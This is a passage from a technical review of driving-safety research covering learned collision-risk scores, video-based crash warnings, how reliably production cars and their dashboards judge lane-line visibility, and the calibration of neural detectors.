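Among about 230 such encounters, one would expect the smallest gap to be 20 metres. In a slow queue with a median gap of 15 metres and the same spread, most drivers would leave less than 20 metres, and the intensity of a 20-metre gap would be only 0.5. A single threshold on *n* can therefore work in both places, unlike a threshold in metres.

Jiao and colleagues trained their metric on lane changes that drones filmed over German motorways, then tested it on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car study. They counted the last three seconds before the closest approach as dangerous and the first three seconds of each recording as safe. At its best threshold, an intensity of 17, the metric warned in 63 of the 66 dangerous periods and three of the safe ones. Time-to-collision, with a threshold of 4.2 seconds, warned in 62 of the dangerous periods and none of the safe ones.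 The new metric was no better on this test, probably because most of the events were rear-end conflicts, for which time-to-collision works well.

The two metrics differed far more on the German lane changes. Together they flagged 750 conflicts, 665 of them by the new metric alone and 18 by time-to-collision alone. Nobody had labelled these encounters as safe or dangerous, so the 665 may be hazards that time-to-collision misses or harmless moments when two cars were unusually close.

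### The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure

*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) is a later, larger test in which a neural network estimates μ and σ from the context. The resulting Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) gives a score of log₁₀ *n*. A score of zero corresponds to the median gap, and each additional point means that the gap is ten times as extreme.

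The training data contain no crashes or near-crashes. They come from three sources: uneventful driving from SHRP2, an American study that recorded driving in more than 3,300 participants' vehicles between 2010 and 2013; encounters between human road users at American urban intersections; and the German lane changes. Jiao and colleagues drew about 522,000 samples from each source and trained different versions of the measure on different combinations.

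The test set contained 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes from SHRP2, along with 3,777 safe periods involving other vehicles in the same recordings. The basic version uses only the road users' current motion and sizes, and was trained only on the German lane changes. It reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.900. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity, so a perfect detector would score 1.

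The table compares it with four hand-designed measures for movement in two dimensions. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe periods that trigger an alert, averaged over all settings that detect at least 90 per cent of dangerous events. The warning times are for each measure's most accurate setting.

| Measure | Precision-recall area | False-alarm rate | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
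| GSSM | 0.900 | 27% | 2.60 s |
| Emergency index (strength of evasive action needed) | 0.842 | 75% | 2.26 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.824 | 44% | 2.78 s |
| Two-dimensional time-to-collision | 0.818 | 86% | 2.83 s |
| Time advantage (predicted post-encroachment time) | 0.700 | 59% | 1.73 s |

The learned measure is clearly more accurate, but it does not give the earliest warnings, and it still raises many false alarms at high sensitivity. When it detected 90 per cent of dangerous periods, 81 per cent of its alerts were correct, and it raised a false alarm in about one in seven safe periods, each only a few seconds long.

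GSSM's advantage also varies with the type of event. In rear-end conflicts, the emergency index had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.911) than a version of GSSM that also used weather, lighting, road surface, traffic and the previous 2.5 seconds of motion (0.858). That version did better in conflicts with vehicles in adjacent lanes, with an area of 0.771 against 0.698 for the best hand-made measure. Conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and animals were the hardest. At 90 per cent sensitivity and above, its average false-alarm rate was 69 per cent for these conflicts, compared with 11 per cent for rear-end conflicts. Only 31 events involved pedestrians, cyclists or animals, and the training data contain few encounters of this kind.

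Jiao and colleagues also estimated which inputs most influenced the score. The direction of the gap had the most influence for danger from an adjacent lane, and the road users' motion over about the previous 1.5 seconds had the most for crossing and turning. In rain and on roads that were not dry, the direction of the gap and the road surface mattered most. These results describe how the network calculates its score but do not establish what causes crashes. For example, a high ranking for relative speed would not prove that driving more slowly would have prevented a particular collision.

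The way the test events were selected may have made every method look better than it is. The SHRP2 records do not identify which vehicle the driver nearly hit, so the team ran all the methods, including several versions of the GSSM, and kept an event only if enough of them picked the same vehicle. This reduced 4,875 events to 2,591. Events that were difficult for most of the methods were therefore likely to be excluded.

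### Unusual does not mean dangerous

The GSSM assumes that, within one context, a smaller gap means a higher risk. This is reasonable, but it does not establish that the usual gap is safe. Suppose that drivers on a crowded motorway usually travel at 30 m/s with gaps of 20 metres. A car at that distance gets a score of zero. Yet if the leader brakes hard and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, the follower needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a crash. The score can also overstate risk. A driver who passes a badly parked van at walking pace may leave a much smaller gap than usual and still be able to stop almost at once.

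Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, make this objection and propose to learn from comparisons instead. Nobody can say whether the risk at a particular moment is 0.2 or 0.3, but it is often clear which of two moments is more dangerous. They build their pairs in three ways:

- Within an event that ends in a crash or near-crash, a later moment ranks above an earlier one.
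- Any moment from such an event ranks above any moment from a safe sequence.
- If the researchers take a recorded moment and make one quantity worse, for example by shortening the gap or raising the closing speed, the altered moment ranks above the original.

A neural network gives each moment a score *R*. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, then gives the probability that moment *a* is more dangerous than moment *b*:

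*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the rankings in the data as probable as possible. Comparisons alone do not set the scale, so another part of the training ties moments close to impact to a fixed high score. Some pairs will be ranked wrongly because a conflict can ease for a second before it gets worse, but the model can tolerate some of this noise.

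The training set was small, with 180 conflict sequences and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study. The team made about 10,000 pairs from these for each training run. They tested the score first on held-back 100-Car events, then on crashes from SHRP2, which was not used in training. In the next table, the false-alarm rate is again an average over settings with at least 90 per cent sensitivity. Precision is the best that each method achieved at those settings, and lead time is the longest average warning at a precision of at least 90 per cent.

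| Test and method | False-alarm rate | Precision | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car: comparison-based score | 2.9% | 99.4% | 4.32 s |
| 100-Car: GSSM | 17.2% | 97.2% | 3.49 s |
| 100-Car: emergency index | 16.1% | 97.3% | 3.45 s |
| 100-Car: time advantage | 16.0% | 98.1% | 2.94 s |
| SHRP2: comparison-based score | 14.2% | 93.7% | 5.96 s |
| SHRP2: GSSM | 23.5% | 93.7% | 2.63 s |
| SHRP2: emergency index | 55.0% | 70.2% | 2.09 s |
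| SHRP2: time advantage | 55.8% | 75.6% | 0.75 s |

On the SHRP2 crashes, the new comparison-based score gave more than twice as much warning as the GSSM, with almost the same precision. Their false-alarm rates differ because that column also covers the settings needed to catch the last few crashes. The new score therefore helps most when a system must catch almost every crash. If catching nine in ten is enough, it produces about as many false alarms as the GSSM.

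The lead time of 5.96 seconds needs some caution because Li and colleagues count from when the score first crosses the threshold, even if it later drops back, whereas Jiao and colleagues count from the last crossing before impact. The training may also favour early alerts, because it ranks every moment of a conflict sequence above every safe moment, including moments before anything has gone wrong. For *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025), ten people with defensive-driving certificates watched dashcam recordings of 726 collisions and marked when they would have acted. The median was 1.7 seconds before impact, and 90 per cent of the responses fell between 0.7 and 3.5 seconds. An alert six seconds before impact could help planning software leave more room, but a driver might see no reason for it.

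To find where the improvement came from, Li and colleagues also trained on one type of pair at a time, using 60 per cent of the training events. The average false-alarm rate was about 9 per cent for rankings within an event, about 10 per cent for comparisons between dangerous and safe sequences, and 39 per cent for the altered moments. Simulated traffic alone was nearly useless for real roads, although it helped when real events were scarce. Retraining the GSSM on the rankings within events lowered its false-alarm rate only from 17.2 to 16.8 per cent. The retrained version could still measure danger only by how rare a gap was, which probably limited what it could learn.

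Another way to keep a learned score from rating situations as dangerous just because they are rare is to keep it close to a physical formula. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the time a driver needs to react and brake enough to remove the closing speed, plus a margin for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 6 m/s², this comes to about 2.7 seconds before the margin. A neural network can adjust the typical value to the context, but only to between half and twice the formula's result. The published version evaluates a drive afterwards, using what the other road users did, so it cannot yet warn a moving car.

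### Warnings straight from video

All these scores need the positions and speeds of nearby road users, which the car must first extract from its sensor data. A video model can skip this step and estimate the probability of a collision directly from the images. This approach suits a simple dashcam and lets the model use cues that positions and speeds leave out, such as a pedestrian's posture.

Much of the earlier research trained such models to anticipate any accident in view, whether or not it involved the filming car. Goldshmidt and colleagues at the dashcam company Nexar found that in three widely used collections of accident videos, between 40 and 92 per cent of the accidents did not involve the filming car. A model trained on these may raise the same alert for a crash two lanes away as for one straight ahead. When the team tested two earlier models only on accidents that involved the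 filming car, both did little better than chance. On Nexar's own clips, the models' warnings came on average more than nine seconds before the collision, which is implausibly early and suggests that the alerts had little to do with the coming crash.

Nexar's system starts from V-JEPA2, Meta's video network, which was trained to predict hidden parts of a scene. Nexar then trains it on collisions, near-collisions and normal driving, as seen from the car involved. To build the second version, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (*Beyond the Beep*, 2026) ran the first on millions of unlabelled drives, had people check the clips it rated as risky, and added those it had confidently misjudged to the examples of safe driving. The labelled collection grew from 40,000 to 178,500 videos.

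On a set of 888 clips of rarer situations, such as fog, snow and animals on the road, the new version gave a warning before 91 per cent of the events, on average 1.31 seconds ahead. It caught only 79 per cent of the animal events, partly because animals often enter the road suddenly. A much smaller version caught only 86 per cent of the events overall but had a longer average lead time, 1.46 seconds, because it missed more of the difficult cases where warnings come late, and missed events are left out of the average. Lead times can therefore be misleading unless they are reported with the number of misses.

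Researchers have also tried vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter model Cosmos-Reason2 on their own data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.82 on the 888 clips, compared with 0.96 for the video network. They found a vision-language model more useful for explaining an alert. Training a four-billion-parameter model on annotated frames raised the share of cases in which its short instruction to the driver exactly matched the human label from 12 to 44 per cent.

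*Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, September 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It describes VLAlert, which uses a vision-language model to choose once a second between staying silent, observing and alerting. The choice also determines what the model sees next. After "silent" it receives frames spread over a long period, and after "alert" closely spaced frames that show fast movement. "Observe" postpones an uncertain warning while the system collects more evidence.

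VLAlert did slightly better than a version of Nexar's openly available model on clips from four dashcam collections. But Wang and colleagues trained only the final stage of Nexar's model, leaving its video network unchanged. In Nexar's own experiments, training the whole network brought the largest improvement, so the comparison does not show that a vision-language model is the better choice.

Both systems also raised many alerts at the wrong time. Only about 19 per cent of VLAlert's alert moments, and 18 per cent of the other model's, fell within the five seconds before an event. Some of the rest came too early in clips that ended in an accident, and others came in clips where nothing happened. VLAlert merges consecutive alerts before it warns the driver, so a driver would hear fewer warnings than there were alert moments.

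### What short clips cannot show

Wang and colleagues point out that tests built around accidents provide little evidence about nuisance alerts. Two of the datasets that Nexar examined, DoTA and DADA-2000, contain no videos of normal driving. To measure false alarms on them, Goldshmidt and colleagues had to use the first four seconds of some of the accident videos as examples of safe driving.

When a dataset does include normal driving, the choice of clips can make the task too easy. *VAGNet* (2026) describes a dataset in which the accident videos and the normal ones differ in picture quality, so a model can tell them apart without analysing the traffic. In the 100-Car test by Li and colleagues, the safe sequences exclude any deceleration above 1.5 m/s², because harder braking might be a response to a hidden hazard. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes much of the firm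 braking at traffic lights and in queues, where an oversensitive detector would be most likely to raise a false alarm.

A false-alarm rate per clip is also hard to convert into a rate per hour. In a test that used one two-second stretch of each video, the second Nexar model gave false alarms on 4.6 per cent of the safe clips. If each of the 1,800 such stretches in an hour of driving had the same independent chance of a false alarm, a driver would get about 83 an hour. The real number could be far lower, because most driving is less eventful than the selected clips and one misleading scene can affect many stretches in a row, but it could also be high on a busy street. The test cannot determine the hourly rate. Its precision figures also do not apply to ordinary roads, because half of its clips show a collision or near-collision, and such events are rare in ordinary driving.

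Some newer tests have the same gap. The accident task in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) requires only one warning per video. Wang and colleagues also tested VLAlert on 221 recordings in which a driver had taken over from a driver assistance system for safety reasons. It raised an alert in the five seconds before 89 per cent of these takeovers, compared with 74 per cent for the Nexar-based model. This is encouraging, because the drivers had judged these situations dangerous. But every recording contains a takeover, so the test cannot show how often the system would have interrupted a driver who had no reason to act. Measuring that requires counting alerts per hour in long, unselected recordings of ordinary trips.

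## How does a vehicle judge whether it can see the lane, and how reliable is that judgement?

Even when other traffic poses no danger, a car may be unable to follow its lane because it cannot tell where the lane is. Most production cars look for lane lines with a camera behind the windscreen. Lane keeping assistance, which steers to keep the car between those lines, was standard equipment on 1.4 per cent of United States vehicles from model year 2015 and 86.3 per cent from model year 2023, according to figures cited in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). While it is switched on, the system has to keep judging whether the lines are clear enough to steer by.

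### From a camera image to a lane line

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GFSR*, describe a lane detector that follows a common design:

1. A neural network turns the image into maps of visual features. Coarse maps capture the layout of the road, and fine maps preserve detail.
2. The network starts from 192 candidate lines. Each has a starting point, a direction and 72 points at fixed heights in the image.
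3. In three rounds, the network examines the features along each candidate and shifts the line to fit them better.
4. A separate output gives each candidate a number between 0 and 1, which is the confidence that it is a lane line.
5. The software discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold.
6. Where several of the remaining candidates overlap, the software keeps the one with the highest confidence and deletes the others. This step is called non-maximum suppression.

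Lane detection produces a few lines, each with a confidence score. The planning software uses the lines to steer, and a monitor can use the scores to decide when to warn the driver, as the CARLA toolkit does.

The network learns to assign confidence from training candidates, each labelled 1 if it matches a real line and 0 if it does not. This part of the training teaches the network to estimate whether a line exists, but does not reward it for placing the line precisely.

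### Whether a line exists and where it lies

To measure how accurately a system has located a lane line, researchers widen the detected line and the true line into strips. They then divide the area the strips share by the total area they cover. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the strips do not overlap.

In the GFSR paper, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between an ordinary detector's confidence and this overlap. Some candidates were poorly positioned despite high confidence. This was a particular problem on bends, where the detector could keep a nearly straight line and delete a less confident candidate that followed the curve. A car steering by the straight line would drift towards the edge of the lane while the detector's confidence stayed high.

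Their remedy is a second output that estimates the overlap. In theory, the best score for a candidate is the probability that the line exists multiplied by the overlap to expect if it does. The team's practical version is

score = *p* (0.4 + 0.6*q*)

where *p* is the confidence that the line exists and *q* is the estimated overlap. Suppose that one candidate has a *p* of 0.90 and a *q* of 0.50, and that another has a *p* of 0.80 and a *q* of 0.90. Ordinary confidence favours the first. The combined scores are 0.63 and 0.75, so the new method keeps the better-placed line.

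The combined score had a correlation of 0.69 with the true overlap. This makes it better for ranking candidates but does not show that it is calibrated.

Detection improved slightly overall and more on bends. On CULane, a collection of road images from more than 55 hours of driving, the F1 score was 81.5 per cent, up from 81.1 per cent for an earlier detector. On bends it was 77.7 per cent, up from 74.7 per cent. Part of that gain came from another addition, which corrects the line point by point.

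In these scores, a line counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. The strips are 30 pixels wide, so a line that runs parallel to the true one can be 10 pixels out and still pass. An overlap of 0.75 allows an error of about 4 pixels, and 0.9 allows less than 2. The new detector's F1 score on bends fell to 50.5 per cent at 0.75 and 6.8 per cent at 0.9. It usually found the line but rarely placed it to within a pixel or two. Such an error can matter far ahead of the car, where each pixel covers more road.

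### What the car passes on

Drivers do not see these numbers. The dashboard usually shows only whether the system has found the lane. Manufacturers do not disclose the underlying confidence, but a car's controllers exchange messages over an internal network, the CAN bus, and outsiders can record those messages.

*OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale, with 389 hours of driving in 62 car models. The team recorded 323 of those hours in rented cars around Tampa, Florida, and users of a driver assistance device made by comma.ai contributed the rest. The device sits behind the windscreen, films the road and records the car's CAN messages. It also runs openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system whose vision model calculates its own confidence for each lane line. Openpilot did not steer in the Florida tests, so the recordings contain two independent judgements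 of the same road, the car's and openpilot's.

Cars from different makers pass on different amounts of information. For their study of the dashboard display, Yang and colleagues decoded three versions:

- Toyota and Lexus cars send a display code. Codes 1 and 3 mean that the car has detected the lane, 2 means that it has not, and 0 appears when lane keeping is inactive.
- Hyundai cars send a confidence level from 0 to 3, where 0 means not detected.
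- Honda cars send a probability. Yang and colleagues counted values below 0.5 as not detected.

When a system has only two states, a line with a confidence of 0.51 looks the same as one with 0.99. The meaning of the codes can also be uncertain, because researchers often have to work it out by comparing the messages with what the car does. The OpenLKA dataset paper gives an example where 2 means a faded line and 3 means a lane departure. In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, a second paper on the same recordings, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) take 3 to mean a clearly detected line of a special type, such as a dashed or yellow one.

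### What makes markings hard to read

A camera finds a line by its contrast with the road. Chaudhary (2021), in *Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System*, defines the contrast ratio as

contrast = (*I*line − *I*road) / *I*road

where *I* is the brightness in the image. A white line with a brightness of 180 on dark asphalt with a brightness of 60 has a contrast of 2. On pale concrete with a brightness of 150, the same paint has a contrast of only 0.2. At night, contrast depends largely on retroreflectivity, which is how much of the headlights' light the marking sends back towards the car. Wear reduces it, and so can a film of water. Earlier tests on tracks and instrumented roads, which Yang and colleagues review, found that retroreflectivity, contrast and rainfall all affect lane detection.

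The GFSR detector's results on CULane give an idea of how much different conditions matter:

| Scene | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Normal | 94.3% |
| Arrows on the road | 90.5% |
| Shadow | 83.5% |
| Crowded road | 80.2% |
| Bend | 77.7% |
| Night | 76.6% |
| Dazzling light | 76.0% |
| No visible line | 55.4% |

The improved score did not help in scenes with no visible line, where the detector has to infer the lane from its surroundings. The earlier detector did slightly better on these scenes, at 56.3 per cent.

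Two Dutch theses tested production cars on public roads, and their results for night driving look quite different. Reddy (2019), in *Road Infrastructure Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, analysed about 600 kilometres of driving on provincial roads in a Volkswagen e-Golf and a Toyota Auris. The cars were most likely to detect both lines in the dark on unlit roads. Next came rain by day, cloud and clear weather, then streetlights, rain in the dark and, last, rain under streetlights. Almost all the daytime rain was light, which may explain why it hindered detection so little.

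For the other thesis, Chaudhary filmed the dashboards of two cars from different makers on a route of about 200 kilometres in January 2021. None of the conditions on the route affected one car's lane detection. The other car detected lanes less often in daylight, on wet roads and where the lines were dashed, and it failed to detect lanes less than 3 metres wide. Better paint might therefore help one car a great deal and make no difference to another on the same road.

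Darkness probably helps because headlights make the paint stand out and there is no sun to cause glare or shadows. The poor night score on CULane does not necessarily contradict this. Street lighting could explain part of the difference, since Reddy found that it made detection worse. The Dutch studies also recorded only whether a car reported a line, while CULane requires the line to be in the right place too.

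In both theses, detection was better at higher speeds, at least up to 90 km/h. This is probably because faster roads tend to be straighter and have better markings, not because speed itself makes paint easier to see. Neither study could vary one condition while holding the others constant.

The OpenLKA recordings come from harder driving, because the team chose routes with sharp curves, unclear markings and heavy rain. Visibility problems accounted for more than 60 per cent of the times lane keeping switched itself off. In their performance evaluation, Wang and colleagues found that the most common factors in failures were faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves, and that faded markings were especially troublesome when combined with poor light, bad weather or complicated road layouts. In one recording, a car on a pale road with white lines drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8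 metres to the left, where a large truck was passing, and the driver had to take over.

Misleading marks may be worse than missing ones. At ramps and merges, where a line ends or splits, some cars in the recordings followed the wrong line. Reddy's hazard analysis lists other things a camera could mistake for a lane line: old markings left after roadworks, strips of asphalt repair, and long shadows from crash barriers. Missing paint should lower the detector's confidence, but an old marking can be sharp, so the detector would be right that a line exists and the car would still steer to the wrong place.

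A car can also leave its lane when it has detected the lines correctly, and lane confidence would give no warning of this. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 metres to the outside of a sharp left-hand bend, apparently because its software limits how hard or how quickly it may steer. When a car enters a bend at constant speed, its steering force has to build up at a rate that grows with the cube of the speed, so going from 80 to 100 km/h nearly doubles that rate. Using a statistical model of the recordings, Wang and colleagues estimate that the risk of drifting rises markedly on bends with a radius below about 167 metres, and that lane keeping becomes less reliable above about 98 km/h.

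### Does the dashboard report a lost lane?

A driver may reasonably rely on a display that shows the car has detected the lane. Yang and colleagues tested whether these displays are reliable in production cars. They used about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of driving from 13 models made by Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. The recordings came from a part of OpenLKA devoted to difficult driving.

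The obvious problem is that nobody knows, second by second, whether the markings were readable. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing three imperfect signals:

- the displayed status, detected or not detected;
- openpilot's confidence in the lane lines, which counts as low when it is below 0.5;
- the driver's steering, which counts as a response if the force on the wheel exceeds that vehicle's 95th percentile within the next three seconds.

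They then fitted a latent-class model, a method that medical researchers use to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. The model assumes that each second is either degraded, meaning that the markings are hard to perceive, or not. Let π be the share of degraded seconds, and let *Se* and *Sp* be the sensitivity and specificity of each signal. The probability that all three signals indicate a problem at once is then

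*P* = π *Se*₁ *Se*₂ *Se*₃ + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂)(1 − *Sp*₃)

The first part covers degraded seconds in which all three signals are right, and the second part covers non-degraded seconds in which all three are wrong. Similar formulas apply to the other combinations. Three yes-or-no signals have eight combinations, whose shares must add up to 100 per cent, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the share of degraded seconds, three sensitivities and three specificities. The software searches for the values that best reproduce the observed shares.

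By this estimate, 13 per cent of the seconds were degraded. The display reported "not detected" in only 47 per cent of these seconds (95 per cent confidence interval 34 to 62 per cent), while openpilot's confidence was low in 80 per cent of them. Openpilot also raised far fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 99 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the display. Only 30 per cent of the display's "not detected" reports came during degraded seconds, and the share would be even lower in easier driving.

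The team also made a comparison that does not depend on the model, looking at every episode in which openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds. In half of these episodes, the display never indicated a problem. In the other half, it usually indicated one in the same second that confidence fell.

The makes differed widely:

| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
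| Models | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Seconds of driving | 16,605 | 18,744 | 4,451 |
| Sensitivity of the display | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Specificity of the display | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| Low-confidence episodes with no report | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Seconds per hour with low confidence but a "detected" display | 271 | 209 | 37 |

Honda's result suggests that a production car can report lost lanes much more completely. But the result comes from one model and 80 one-minute clips, and the Honda drove on easier roads: an estimated 5 per cent of its seconds were degraded, compared with 14 per cent for each of the others. The cars also drove in different places, so the table does not compare manufacturers fairly.

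The status did not vary consistently with the condition of the paint. Hyundai's display showed "not detected" in about 23 per cent of seconds on faded markings and 14 per cent on clear ones, while Toyota's showed it in 21 per cent on faded markings and 31 per cent on clear ones. Much of the variation came from the choice of car. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the status from the vehicle model alone. Given one "not detected" second and one "detected" second at random, it ranked them correctly 73 per cent of the time. Adding the markings, light, traffic, speed and curvature raised this only to 80 per cent.

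### How much depends on the reference

The latent-class model treats no signal as the truth, but its estimate of which seconds were degraded follows openpilot closely. The display showed "not detected" in 1,818 of the 4,054 seconds when openpilot's confidence was low, or 45 per cent, which is almost the same as the display's estimated sensitivity of 47 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how reliable openpilot's confidence is. A Toyota's camera may sometimes have a good view of a line that openpilot has lost, and the study would then count a correct display as a failure.

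The model also assumes that the three signals' errors are independent, which is doubtful for two cameras pointed at the same road, since glare may blind both. Yang and colleagues could not measure how strongly the errors were related, so they repeated the calculation with several assumed values. The display's sensitivity was then between 39 and 45 per cent, which suggests that the original estimate is, if anything, too high. This check covers shared errors, but it would not reveal a weakness that only openpilot has. The team suggests having people label the scenes, which would be a more direct test.

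Because the clips were chosen for their difficulty, they are useful for studying failures, but the 13 per cent of degraded seconds and the hourly figures do not apply to an ordinary commute.

### Frequent losses or long ones

The share of time for which a display reports a lost lane can be misleading, because it combines two things: how often the car loses the lane and how quickly it finds it again. Let *L* be the probability that a detected lane becomes "not detected" in the next second, and let *R* be the probability that a lost lane comes back. Over a long drive, the number of losses has to match the number of recoveries. If *p* is the share of time for which the lane is lost, then (1 − *p*)*L* = *pR*, and so

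*p* = *L* / (*L* + *R*)

The average outage lasts 1/*R* seconds. Two invented displays with the same share of lost time can then behave very differently:

| Loss rate per second | Recovery rate per second | Share of time lost | Average outage | Outages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 20% | 25 s | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | 5 s | 144 |

At 90 km/h, a car covers 625 metres in 25 seconds and 125 metres in 5 seconds. Software might bridge the shorter gap by extending the last reliable line, but the longer gap could include a whole bend. But a driver might soon ignore a display that reports a lost lane 144 times an hour.

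The formula also helps to explain Toyota's odd result on faded paint. Yang and colleagues found that these cars lost faded lines about as often as clear ones, at 0.95 times the rate, but recovered them 1.57 times as fast. On clear markings, the ratio of lost to detected time was 31 to 69, or 0.45. Multiplying this by 0.95 and dividing by 1.57 gives 0.27, which means faded lines were lost 21 per cent of the time, as the team observed. The faster recovery was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance, and it is unclear why a car would find worn paint again sooner.

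Hyundai's display matched expectations more closely, with a median outage of 5 seconds on clear markings and 14 seconds on faded ones. Both figures are too low, because the clips last only a minute and many outages were still continuing when the clip ended.

### What happens when the display stays silent

Yang and colleagues call a second of driving "silent" if the display shows a detected lane while openpilot's confidence is low. An average hour had 216 silent seconds. Most were probably harmless, because in 78 per cent of them the driver was already steering, usually through a sharp turn at low speed.

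Drivers steered hard more often after silent seconds because they were following bends, not because they had noticed a problem that the display did not show. They steered hard within three seconds of 27 per cent of silent seconds, compared with 6 per cent of seconds in which both the display and openpilot indicated that the lane was visible. The difference disappeared once the team allowed for how sharply the road curved.

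The other 22 per cent, about 48 seconds an hour, are more worrying because the driver applied little force to the wheel, so the car was largely steering itself. In the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane had a median standard deviation of 12.2 centimetres, compared with 4.2 centimetres when display and openpilot agreed and the driver was equally passive. Differences in speed, road and car model explained part of this gap, but after adjustment for them the standard deviation was still 5.4 centimetres, or about 60 per cent, higher. The car moved sideways by more than half a metre in 46 per cent of cases when the two disagreed, compared with 6 per cent when they agreed. On straight roads alone, the figures were 36 and 3 per cent.

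These measurements have a serious weakness because the position in the lane comes from openpilot's own reading of the lane lines, which becomes noisier when its confidence is low. Some of the sideways movement may therefore be measurement error. Yang and colleagues point out that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, which is somewhat reassuring, but openpilot's confidence was low in those seconds too. The sample is also small, with only 500 such seconds. An independent measurement, such as precise satellite positioning on a detailed map, would show how far the cars really moved.

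### Steering more cautiously

When the lane becomes doubtful, a car may still have one good line to follow, so it does not have to hand over control immediately. In the OpenLKA recordings, a Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the centre of its lane where the road divided and the markings on one side changed. Wang and colleagues suspect that its software follows the line that stays the same, though they could not inspect the software itself.

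Another option is to allow for error in the lane estimate when choosing a path. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the estimate could be 0.3 metres out, only 0.5 metres of that is safe to use. A controller that treats the estimate as exact might use the full 0.8 metres when cutting a corner, and so cross the line.

Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025), in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, built a controller that considers several possible roads at once:

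1. The software estimates the centreline from a camera that also measures depth, and describes it as a smooth curve.
2. It changes the parameters of the curve at random to produce up to 100 alternatives, and discards any that stray more than 10 centimetres from the estimate.
3. It keeps the original estimate and the alternatives that differ from it most.
4. It looks for one sequence of steering and speed commands that would keep the car within the edges of all these roads.
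5. The car carries out the first command, and the process starts again with a new image, 30 times a second.

The team tested the controller in a simulation of miniature racing cars on tracks 50 centimetres wide. On one track, a controller that treated its estimate as exact strayed up to 22.6 centimetres from the true centreline, close to the edge at 25 centimetres. A version that considered ten possible roads strayed at most 17.6 centimetres. On another track, a version with five possible roads was only slightly slower than the ordinary controller, averaging 1.47 metres per second compared with 1.49.

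The 10-centimetre limit is slightly more than the largest error, 8.8 centimetres, that the team had measured for its road estimates in simulation. With this limit, the largest deviation on the second track was 19.0 centimetres. The deviation was higher with a 5-centimetre limit (22.6 centimetres), because the alternatives did not cover the real errors, and with a 20-centimetre limit (22.4 centimetres), probably because the controller had to allow for too many unlikely roads.

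The simulated roads were flat and empty, with a clearly visible centreline and a known width, and the car always had exact data on its position. Photographs from a physical model car on a track one metre wide produced errors of up to 29 centimetres, more than half the distance from the centre to the edge. Trisovic and colleagues did not test the cautious controller on that track, and they do not guarantee that it will keep a car on the road.

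The method also relies on a limit that engineers set in advance, so if the paint gets fainter and the errors grow, the controller still allows for only the same narrow range of roads. The team proposes adjusting the limit while driving, based on how well the fitted curve matches the camera's measurements. That would let the car slow down and keep further from the edges when the markings are poor, but only if the measure of uncertainty rises when the estimate is wrong.

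## How can a neural network signal that it may be wrong?

Neural networks detect the pedestrians, vehicles and signs around a car and attach a score to each detection. A detector might draw a box around a figure at the kerb and give it a score of 0.9. Ordinary training does not guarantee that this score means a 90 per cent chance that somebody is standing there, though planning software could naturally treat it that way.

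### Why a score is not a probability

For each candidate box, the last layer of the network produces a number called a logit, *z*, which can take any value. A formula then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes 0.95. The result looks like a probability, but the formula does not make it match how often the network is right. Training rewards high scores for correct answers on the training images. Once a large network gets nearly all of those images right, it can still improve its training result by producing larger logits. Its scores on new images then become more extreme too, although it makes more mistakes on them. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) describes this overconfidence as a known weakness of neural object detectors.

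To measure calibration, researchers sort the detections into bins by score. In each bin they compare the average score, *s*, with the share of detections that are correct, π, and then average the differences:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) |*s*ᵦ − πᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of detections in bin *b*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections. It scores 600 of them at about 0.9, and 80 per cent of these are correct. It scores the other 400 at about 0.6, and 55 per cent of these are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 per cent.

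*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that several calibration measures designed for object detection do not account for missed objects. By these measures, a detector could miss half the pedestrians on a street and still have a calibration error of zero, because a missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no score.

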